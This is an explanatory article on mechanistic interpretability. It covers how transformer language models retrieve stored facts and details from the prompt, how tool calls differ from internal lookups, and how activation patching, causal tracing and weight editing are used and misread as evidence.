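# Interpreting retrieval and tool calls inside neural networks

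## What counts as a lookup or a call inside a network

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Paris". The prompt doesn't contain that information, so the network brought it in somewhere between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, try to find such steps and explain how they work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them.

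Interpretability researchers describe some steps inside a network with terms borrowed from programming: lookup, pointer, address and call. The terms fit closely in some cases and loosely in others. Judging the fit requires a basic understanding of the transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced and that most current language models use.

### One prompt through a transformer

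Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With one token per word, the prompt has eight positions, though real tokenisers may split "Eiffel" into pieces. The network replaces each token with a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and processes the eight vectors in parallel. The running vector at a position is its residual stream. The numbers the network computes at a given layer and position are activations.

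A transformer is a stack of layers. In each one, attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and then an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") processes every position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream and overwrite nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

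$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. The final vector is therefore a plain sum of the starting vector and everything that any component wrote, so an analyst can measure the share of a single component. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it.

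At the last position, the network multiplies the final vector by the output vocabulary matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If "Paris" has a logit 3 higher than "London", it is about twenty times as probable, since $e^3 \approx 20$.

An attention head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. At the current position $t$ it computes a query vector $q_t$. At each available position $s$ it computes a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. All three come from multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The head then compares the query with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

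$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. In an invented example, a head at "of" has scaled scores of 4 for "Tower", 2 for "city" and 0 for the other six tokens. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and six ones, which sum to about 68, so the weights are 0.80, 0.11 and about 0.015 for each other token. The head therefore writes mostly what it read at "Tower". Because the weights always sum to one, a head returns some mixture at every token, even when the text contains nothing relevant.

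In an attention head, queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while values and $W_O$ determine what information it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two computations are separable and studied them as the QK and OV circuits. Their models had at most two layers and no MLP layers, but the algebra of a single head is the same in a large model. This separability is the reason for treating a lookup's address and its content as two different findings.

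An MLP layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Each row of $W_1$ acts as a pattern that the layer compares with the stream, the function $\sigma$ suppresses weak matches, and each neuron that remains active adds its column of $W_2$. The layer can work like a table of facts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised case in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large output weight from it to "in San Francisco" stores the fact. They add that real networks are rarely organised so neatly around single neurons.

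The position of "Eiffel" cannot draw on "Tower", which comes later, so "Tower" is the first place where the network can combine the two words. The studies that Beckmann and Queloz review locate factual recall mainly in MLP layers at the subject's position. An attention head at "of" then brings the recalled information forward. So even a completion as simple as "Paris" probably takes two lookups, one into the weights and one back to an earlier position.

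### Four events that are easy to confuse

To complete the Eiffel Tower prompt as it stands, the model needs a fact that training stored in its weights, because the text doesn't contain it.

Suppose a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location begins with "In this novel the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome." The network can still recall "Paris" from its weights, but it can also fetch "Rome" from the prompt, and the two sources compete. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reports "memory heads", attention heads that push towards the memorised answer, and "in-context heads", which push towards the one in the text. Scaling the output of such a head changed how often the model gave each answer. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared tasks that need stored knowledge with tasks that need the context, and found different heads active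 for the two in every model but one. The division is therefore real, but it does not match the one between attention and MLP layers. Memory heads are attention heads, and Beckmann and Queloz note that heads can recall information through their own value and output matrices. The output alone also cannot establish which source the network used, since both would have given "Paris" if the inserted sentence had said "Paris".

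A third prompt reads: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Eleven years later it was the year". To complete it, the network may have to carry out an internal operation, which is a rule-like computation done entirely in the activations, such as adding numbers or following a variable to its value. The rule may differ from the one people learn at school. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) using a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. The line between an internal operation and fact lookup is also blurred, because a network could store common sums as separate facts. An analyst who sees only the answer "1900" cannot tell whether the network calculated it or retrieved a stored sum.

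The last event involves software outside the network. Many deployed models can write text in a fixed format, for example a search request with the query "Eiffel Tower location". The outside software recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. "Tool call" is literal only in this case, because control passes to another program, which returns a result that the network could not have computed. For the other three events, "call" is an analogy. No component inside a transformer pauses to wait for a result, and every attention head and MLP layer runs at every token in the same order whatever the text. The text changes only the numbers, which determine which key matches and which neuron passes its threshold.

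The word "retrieval" also has two meanings. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches an external document store and pastes passages into the prompt. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses "retrieval heads" to mean attention heads that specialise in fetching what the prompt already contains. Answering with a search tool involves both kinds of retrieval, because the search result is added to the prompt as text and the network still has to fetch the relevant detail from it. If the search was correct but the answer is wrong, the second step may have failed.

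### The parts of a call

Any of the four events can be broken into the same parts. The trigger is whatever makes the event happen in this context and not in another. The argument is the particular thing it concerns, described in terms of the task: a landmark, a pair of numbers, a search string. The address is the internal signal that selects which item comes back. The returned content is the information that arrives, and the later use is what the rest of the network does with it. For the examples above, an analyst might expect to find something like this:

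| Part | Fact from the weights | Detail from the prompt | Internal operation | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A context that needs the tower's location | A context that needs the novel's version | A phrase such as "eleven years later" | A question plus a description of the search tool |
| Argument | The Eiffel Tower | The tower's place in the novel | 1889 and 11 | The search string |
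| Address | Activation pattern at "Tower" that matches rows of $W_1$ | Match between the query at "of" and the key at "Rome" | Signals that pick out the two numbers and the rule | Activations that select this tool, written out as its name |
| Returned content | Information about Paris | The value vector from "Rome" | A representation of 1900 | Text that the software adds to the prompt |
| Later use | Higher logit for "Paris" | Higher logit for "Rome" | Higher logit for "1900" | A further lookup in the prompt |

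The argument of a lookup can differ from its address, the signal that selects what is retrieved. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave language models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. The argument is a character and a container, but the signal that selects the drink encodes order of mention, "first" or "second", rather than any name. One copy of this signal sits beside the drink in the story and another at the end of the prompt, where an attention head matches the two. Prakash and colleagues call these copies the "address" and the "pointer", respectively. Both are used to select the drink, so both belong to the address in the broader sense.

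They separated address from content with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In one run the right answer was "coffee", the second drink in its story. In the other it was "tea", the first drink in a different story. When they copied the activation at the final token from the tea run into the coffee run at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". Beer was the wrong answer to both stories, but it was the first drink in the coffee story, so the activation carried the instruction "first" rather than a particular drink. When they copied the activation after layer 56, the model answered "tea", which shows that the content had arrived by then. The pattern held across 80 pairs of stories.

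Some parts of a lookup can be inside the network while others are outside it. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* describes a system in which outside code hides the whole context from the model. When a separate algorithm decides that the model needs information, the code finds the positions to which the active retrieval heads give most weight and reveals a window of text around them. The trigger is in the outside software and the address comes from inside the network, so asking only whether the model retrieves is too coarse.

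### The instruments

Activations are lists of numbers with no labels, and researchers have a handful of standard ways to read or test them.

The logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the output vocabulary matrix, as if the network ended there: $\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$. If the answer is "Paris" and it first ranks near the top at layer 20, it became readable at about that depth. Middle layers may hold information in a format that $W_U$ does not fit, so a low rank for "Paris" is only weak evidence that a layer lacks the answer.

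A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, one might record the activations at the names of a thousand landmarks, label each with its country, and fit a linear function to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

A steering vector lets the analyst change the activations as well as read them. The analyst commonly averages the activations over prompts that produce one behaviour and subtracts the average over prompts that produce the opposite. Adding a multiple of this difference $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model runs gives $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$. If the behaviour changes, that is evidence that the direction causally influences it, though the addition may also disturb other things.

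A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers propose as one meaningful element of the computation. Single neurons make poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look for better ones with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary $D$, so that $h \approx Dz$ and nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. If the activation has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary is eight times as wide, the dictionary has 32,768 features. Barez and colleagues report that one widely used design is usually set to allow between 32 and 150 features to be active at once. People or language models then label each feature from the texts that activate it most.

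A transcoder imitates an MLP layer by using sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input. Each feature has an input pattern that activates it and a vector that it adds to the output. For a fact stored in the weights, the pattern corresponds roughly to the address and the vector to the content.

### A ladder of claims

People who say that they have "found a lookup" may mean quite different things. It helps to keep five claims apart, each of which needs its own evidence:

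1. An event occurs. At "Tower" or "of", the network brings in information that the stream at that position did not hold before.
2. The analyst knows its address, and can say which signal made this item come back and not another.
3. The analyst knows its content, and can say what arrived: a city, a country, or only a push towards the token "Paris".
4. The analyst knows its use, and can say which later components read the content and how the output depends on it.
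5. The analyst knows its meaning, and can say what the internal state refers to and why that reading is better than its rivals.

"Ladder" is a slightly too tidy word, since researchers often reach these claims out of order. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found features for Texas between the input and the output. When they suppressed those features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence about content and use, because it indicates that an intermediate step represents the state and that the answer depends on it. But their method, which relies on a transcoder that spans many layers, takes the attention patterns of the original run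 as fixed. It can therefore follow information through an attention head, but it can't explain why the head drew on that position, which is the address in a lookup from the prompt.

The claim about meaning is the hardest to establish. Suppose a feature becomes active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, it might still be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general, so someone must check that its strongest activations occur only for this bridge. Even a feature that passes this check might merely correlate with mentions of the bridge. On the accounts of representation that they draw on, the feature must also causally affect what the model does about the bridge, and the model's success at tasks involving the bridge must depend on that effect.

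## Designing an experiment that isolates a lookup or a call

To find the parts of a language model that help it complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", researchers change an activation and see how the output is affected. They can patch in an activation from another run, or ablate (remove or neutralise) a component. Either takes only a few lines of code, and the main difficulty is choosing what to compare.

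### The procedure

The analyst first chooses one number to measure. For the capital prompt, a good choice is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", because a component that raises the logit of every city name equally doesn't change it. For a tool call, the analyst could use the logit of the tool's name minus that of a word that opens an ordinary answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that single-token scores are often too narrow for behaviour the model has to sustain, such as following an instruction.

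The next step is to write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. Here the clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted one is "The capital of Italy is". Patching can reveal only the components that handle the difference between the two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that track the language. The France and Italy pair can't reveal the components that register that a capital is wanted, because both prompts are about capitals. For a tool call, the two prompts might differ only in a verb.

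The model then runs three times. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a clean run that stores the activations, a corrupted run that gives a baseline, and a patched run on the corrupted prompt with one activation taken from the clean run. If $S$ is the score, the normalised recovery is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

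A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. In an invented 30-layer model, suppose the score is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, so the denominator is 8. Patching the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time might give these invented results:

| Patch after layer | Score, patch at the country name | Recovery | Score, patch at "is" | Recovery |
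|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.00 | −4.0 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 0.90 | −3.6 | 0.05 |
| 18 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 28 | −4.0 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The two perfect scores are expected. The prompts differ only at the country name, so swapping the vector there at layer 2 is almost the same as swapping the word. The vector at "is" determines the output, so swapping it near the end has to work. The layers in between are the informative ones, because recovery shifts there from the country name to "is". Attention heads must carry something between those two positions at those layers.

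These numbers don't show whether the heads carry "France" or "Paris". To find out, the analyst could copy the vector at "France" into the prompt "The currency of Japan is". If the model answers "euro", that vector carried the country. If it answers "Paris", the vector already contained the capital or the request for one. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, moving on to single heads and MLP layers, and finishing with path patching, in which a patch affects only one chosen later component. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, notes that researchers sweep over layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of relying on a single patch.

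The last step is to ablate the candidates and run controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) runs two controls. The first patches the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule with unrelated tokens, so any recovery cannot depend on the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of random heads from outside the proposed circuit. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of audio-language models, adds a control patch at layer 1 of the answer position. This patch had almost no effect, which shows that swapping activations does not change the output by itself. A sweep can also fail. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), one model showed full recovery or more at every layer, even the earliest, and the paper set its results aside as an artefact.

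### Restoring and destroying

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean ones. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

Suppose a neuron promotes "Paris" only if it receives both "France" and "capital", and the corrupted prompt is "The currency of Italy is". Restoring either signal alone has no effect because the other is still wrong, but destroying either one prevents the correct answer. If instead two heads each carry "France" and either is enough, restoring one head works, but destroying one changes nothing. The first case shows that a restoring patch can have no effect even when it restores relevant information, so *PatchLens* goes too far when it says that a patch with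 no effect means the information was encoded elsewhere.

A restoring patch can also make a late component seem more important to the lookup than it is. The component's clean activation already reflects the results of earlier layers, so patching it in may be enough to restore the answer even if the lookup happened many layers before.

### Scores and replacements

Probabilities are easier to read than logits, but they distort comparisons between components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

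Measuring probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then continues "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads, two of which push against the right name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted such prompts by swapping a name, which lowered the probability of the right name to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than another 0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and missed the detection threshold of −0.027. Measuring the logit difference instead detected both heads.

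The logit difference can also overstate recovery. In the invented example, a patch that only damages the model, so that it no longer prefers either city, moves the score from −4 to 0. This counts as a recovery of 0.5, even though the patch supplied no information about France. Experimenters can catch this by looking at the two logits separately and checking that the "Paris" logit rose.

Direct logit attribution needs no intervention at all. Because the final residual stream is a sum, an analyst can calculate how much component $c$ added straight to the score:

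$$\text{contribution}_c = \frac{(w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot o_c}{s}$$

Here $w_{\text{Paris}}$ and $w_{\text{Rome}}$ are rows of the output vocabulary matrix, $o_c$ is the vector that the component wrote at the last position, and $s$ is the model's final rescaling factor, held at its value in that run. If a head's output has a dot product of 3 with the "Paris" row and 1 with the "Rome" row, and $s$ is 1, the head contributes 2 of the clean score of 4. The method misses indirect effects. An MLP layer that retrieves "Paris" at the country name writes nothing at "is", so it scores zero, and the method attributes its effect to the head that moves the information to "is".

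To ablate a component, the analyst must choose what to replace its activation with. Zero is the simplest choice, but it has no special meaning in the network. The component's mean activation is somewhat better, though a mean over prompts about capitals removes information about which country was named and keeps the request for a capital. Using an activation resampled from another prompt makes the ablation a destroying patch. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patches between chosen prompts, because the analyst controls what changes and the activations tend to stay closer to ones the model normally produces.

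### How results mislead

After an ablation, later components may make up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they made up for about 70% of the original effect. At that rate, removing a head that contributes 2.0 to the score would lower it by only 0.6. A large direct contribution with a small ablation effect is a sign of this compensation, and ablating the suspected backup heads as well can test for it.

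An intervention can also push the network into states it never normally reaches. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. In the name task, the heads that copy the answer gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. Zhang and Nanda found that noise reduced this to 0.26, with 0.21 on the wrong name. When they swapped the names instead, the heads worked normally on the swapped roles. The choice between noise and swapping also affected conclusions about factual recall. When they patched five neighbouring MLP layers together in the larger GPT-2 XL, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped landmarks. Patching several layers together also exaggerates peaks. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the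 single-layer effects.

Selecting prompts until an effect appears is hard to detect, because normalised recovery gives analysts a legitimate reason to drop some prompts. If the clean and corrupted scores for a prompt differ by only 0.1, a random shift of 0.2 counts as a recovery of 2. But an analyst can bias the result by adjusting the exclusion rule after seeing the scores. A reader can suspect this if a paper doesn't report how many prompts it excluded, or if the effect shrinks on new prompts.

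Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show what open reporting looks like. They asked whether the effect of one head in the name circuit stays the same after an earlier head changes, which patching one head at a time can't generally establish. With $Y(u,v)$ as the score when the earlier head has output $u$ and the later one $v$, and 0 as each head's normal output, they measured

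$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

If the two effects simply add up, $T$ is zero. In a typical run, it was 2.62% of the later head's usual effect, though it reached 17.4% in the worst single state. The researchers reported that 31 of 36 runs passed their screening and that they chose the analysis after seeing the data. They then fixed their criteria before testing 24 new prompts from eight templates. All eight templates met both size limits, but most results for the control heads were too close to numerical noise for a comparison, so the researchers still call the finding exploratory.

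### The subspace patching illusion

An activation carries many things at once, so researchers often patch a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. To copy the part of activation $h_A$ that lies along a unit vector $v$ into $h_B$, they compute

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

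Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and it normally depends only on the third value. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero for every input, though changing it would change the output. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture of the first two, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, so the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to locate where the network stores its input, even though it leaves the third value unchanged.

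Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to switch the model's preference between the two names. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on what it writes. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the equivalent tests, reducing the logit difference by 140.7% when patched intact, 127.5% without the part that the name-copying heads ignore, and 123.6% when they patched the whole vector.

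Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in factual recall, with directions that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They accept that the MLP layer may really contain two signals that normally cancel out, and that only a finer patch can separate them. They consider this less likely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

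### Necessary for this task, or for every task

A component can pass all of these tests because the model needs it for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how often this happens in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions.

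Patching every component separately would have been slow, so the study used two variants of attribution patching. The basic method estimates each effect as the change in activation multiplied by the gradient of the score, $(a' - a) \cdot \partial S/\partial a$. This is an approximation, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists cancelling effects among the method's known failures. The first variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. The second, RelP, changes the rules for calculating the gradient.

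For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A component entered the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of these selections. They then set the circuit to zero on 200 new prompts and calculated three measures:

- Reuse is the average share of a prompt's own selection that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity compares the circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of components. It is the accuracy after ablating the random set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the original accuracy.
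- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
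| Single MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Ablating another task's circuit damaged performance about as much as ablating the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features in one model and found that they behaved much like neurons.

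Replacing activations with means instead of zeros also produced the same overall pattern. The choice of attribution method mattered more. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

A mechanism can be a lookup even if it reuses few features across prompts. In the name task, ablating the features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features sharply reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. Any lookup might show this pattern, because its address and content change with the item. The study did not cover larger models or tasks with several steps, where the balance between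 shared and prompt-specific features could be different.

### A checklist for localisation claims

A reader who meets the claim that a lookup or call happens at a particular place in a network can ask:

1. Do the two prompts differ only in the thing that the claim is about?
2. Did the researchers restore information, destroy it, or both, and does the claim match?
3. Do they report the separate logits, and did the right answer's logit rise?
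4. Does the effect exceed that of unrelated source prompts and of random components of the same number and type?
5. If a component has a large direct contribution but a small ablation effect, did they test for backups?
6. If they patched a single direction, does the effect survive without its inert part, and does patching the whole component agree?
7. How many prompts did they exclude, by what rule, and does the result hold on new ones?
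8. Does ablating the same components damage unrelated tasks just as much?
9. Does the finding survive a different replacement value or attribution method?

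## Tracing a fact stored in the weights

A language model can complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" only from memory, since nothing in the prompt mentions basketball. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Michael Jordan, plays the sport of, basketball). Tracing the fact means finding where "basketball" enters the residual stream, which signal selected it, and how it reaches the last position, where the model must produce it. The standard account of this lookup was developed between 2021 and 2023, and later work has complicated nearly every step.

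### The standard account

In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "Jordan" alone could refer to a country, a river or any number of people. In early layers, attention heads copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that the stream there represents the full name. MLP layers at the same position then add what the model has stored about this person. "Jordan" comes before "plays", so the stream at "Jordan" can't contain information about the question. The MLP layers therefore add many attributes, such as basketball and Chicago, regardless of what follows in the prompt. Other attention heads carry the relation from "plays" and "sport" to the last word, "of". Finally, heads at "of" retrieve "basketball" from the position of "Jordan".

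The MLP step is the lookup into the weights. Written as a sum over neurons, and without the output bias, the MLP formula is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_i)\, v_i$$

where the key $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row of $W_1$ and the value $v_i$ is its column of $W_2$. In an invented example, a neuron's key has a dot product of 2 with the part of the stream that represents "Michael" and 2 with the part that represents "Jordan", and its bias is −3. For "Michael Jordan" the total is 1, so the neuron adds its value, which points towards "basketball". For "Michael Phelps" the total is −1, which $\sigma$ turns into zero. The neuron responds only to the combination.

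Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy proposed that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They found that keys respond to recognisable patterns in the text, and that the values in upper layers tend to favour words likely to come next. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and other colleagues studied the order of steps in recalling a fact. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation words harmed the model's predictions in earlier layers than blocking the subject did, which suggests that information about what is being asked reaches the last position before the answer does.

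It would be natural to expect some head at "of" to fetch exactly "basketball". *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found something less tidy. Some heads promote the subject's attributes whether or not the prompt asks for them, and others promote every plausible answer to the relation, such as all sports. Some do a bit of both, and MLP layers add a further push. The right answer wins because the contributions add up. With invented logits, it might look like this:

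| Contribution | basketball | baseball | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only three candidates, either set of heads alone would give "basketball" a probability of 47%, tied with a wrong answer, while both sets together would give it 79%. An analyst searching for a single component that retrieves "basketball" might not find one, even though the model recalls the fact reliably.

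### Causal tracing, and what editing adds

The evidence that placed facts in MLP layers came largely from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, 2022). Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. To corrupt the prompt, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan". The indirect effect of restoring one activation to its clean value is the change in the probability of the right answer $o$:

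$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

If noise lowers the probability of "basketball" from 0.80 to 0.05, and restoring one MLP output at "Jordan" raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is the increase of 0.30. Averaged over many facts, the effect of MLP layers was largest at the last token of the subject, in a band of layers before the middle of the network. This peak depends partly on the noise, since Zhang and Nanda could barely see it when they swapped one landmark's name for another instead.

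Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite a fact at the place they had located. In their method, ROME, the key is the whole pattern of neuron activations $a^*$ that the subject produces in one MLP layer. To make that pattern return a new output $v^*$, they change the layer's second matrix by

$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(v^* - W_2 a^*)\,(C^{-1}a^*)^\top}{a^{*\top} C^{-1} a^*}$$

where $C$ records how activations vary together on ordinary text. Multiplying $W_2'$ by $a^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. Other subjects change too, in proportion to their overlap with $a^*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and a second athlete's pattern had a tenth of the overlap that $a^*$ has with itself, that athlete's output would shift by a tenth of the change. The factor $C^{-1}$ is there to keep such side effects small for common patterns.

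Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested whether the edits' frequent success meant that tracing had found where facts are stored (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer, and found almost no relationship. Edits often worked well in layers where the tracing effect was small. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing effect did.

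An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layers that store the original fact, because many parts of the network can affect the output. If the original layers contribute 4 to the logit of "basketball" and an edit elsewhere contributes 6 to "baseball", the model answers "baseball" even though the original fact is still in the weights. There is evidence that something similar happens when developers try to remove knowledge from a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open-weight models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights.

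So we can't infer where a fact was stored from a successful edit, or which weights to change from a strong tracing effect. Causal tracing can still identify the path that information takes in a particular run, but we can no longer use edit success to check its results, which had seemed the best independent test.

### Where other models recall facts

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 17 models from four families, testing each on 100 facts it could already complete. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect in the early layers of GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the output of early attention layers also had a large effect. They conclude that the Qwen models store many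 of their facts in early attention.

Its own second experiment points the other way. Choe and colleagues started from a restored state, then held either the attention output or the MLP output of selected layers at its corrupted value. If the restoration effect disappears, the information had to pass through that part. They chose the layers where the effect was most concentrated, and measured how much of it they lost:

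| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test, the Qwen models depend on their MLP layers about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to attention's ability to route information around a severed layer, so they ran a harsher test that set the updates at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. Blocking early attention then did substantial damage in most Qwen models and in Llama-3.2-3B, but not in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. One of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

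These results support the claim that early attention matters in those models, but they give weaker support to the claim that it stores the facts. In the standard account, early attention brings "Michael" to "Jordan". Without it, the MLP layers receive "Jordan" alone and can't look up the right person, wherever the facts are stored. Restoring a clean attention output doesn't locate the facts either, because it supplies the assembled name to every later MLP layer. This explanation would also fit the small losses from severing attention and the large losses from severing MLPs. Comparing single-token subjects with multi-token ones could separate assembling names from storing facts, since a single-token name needs no assembly.

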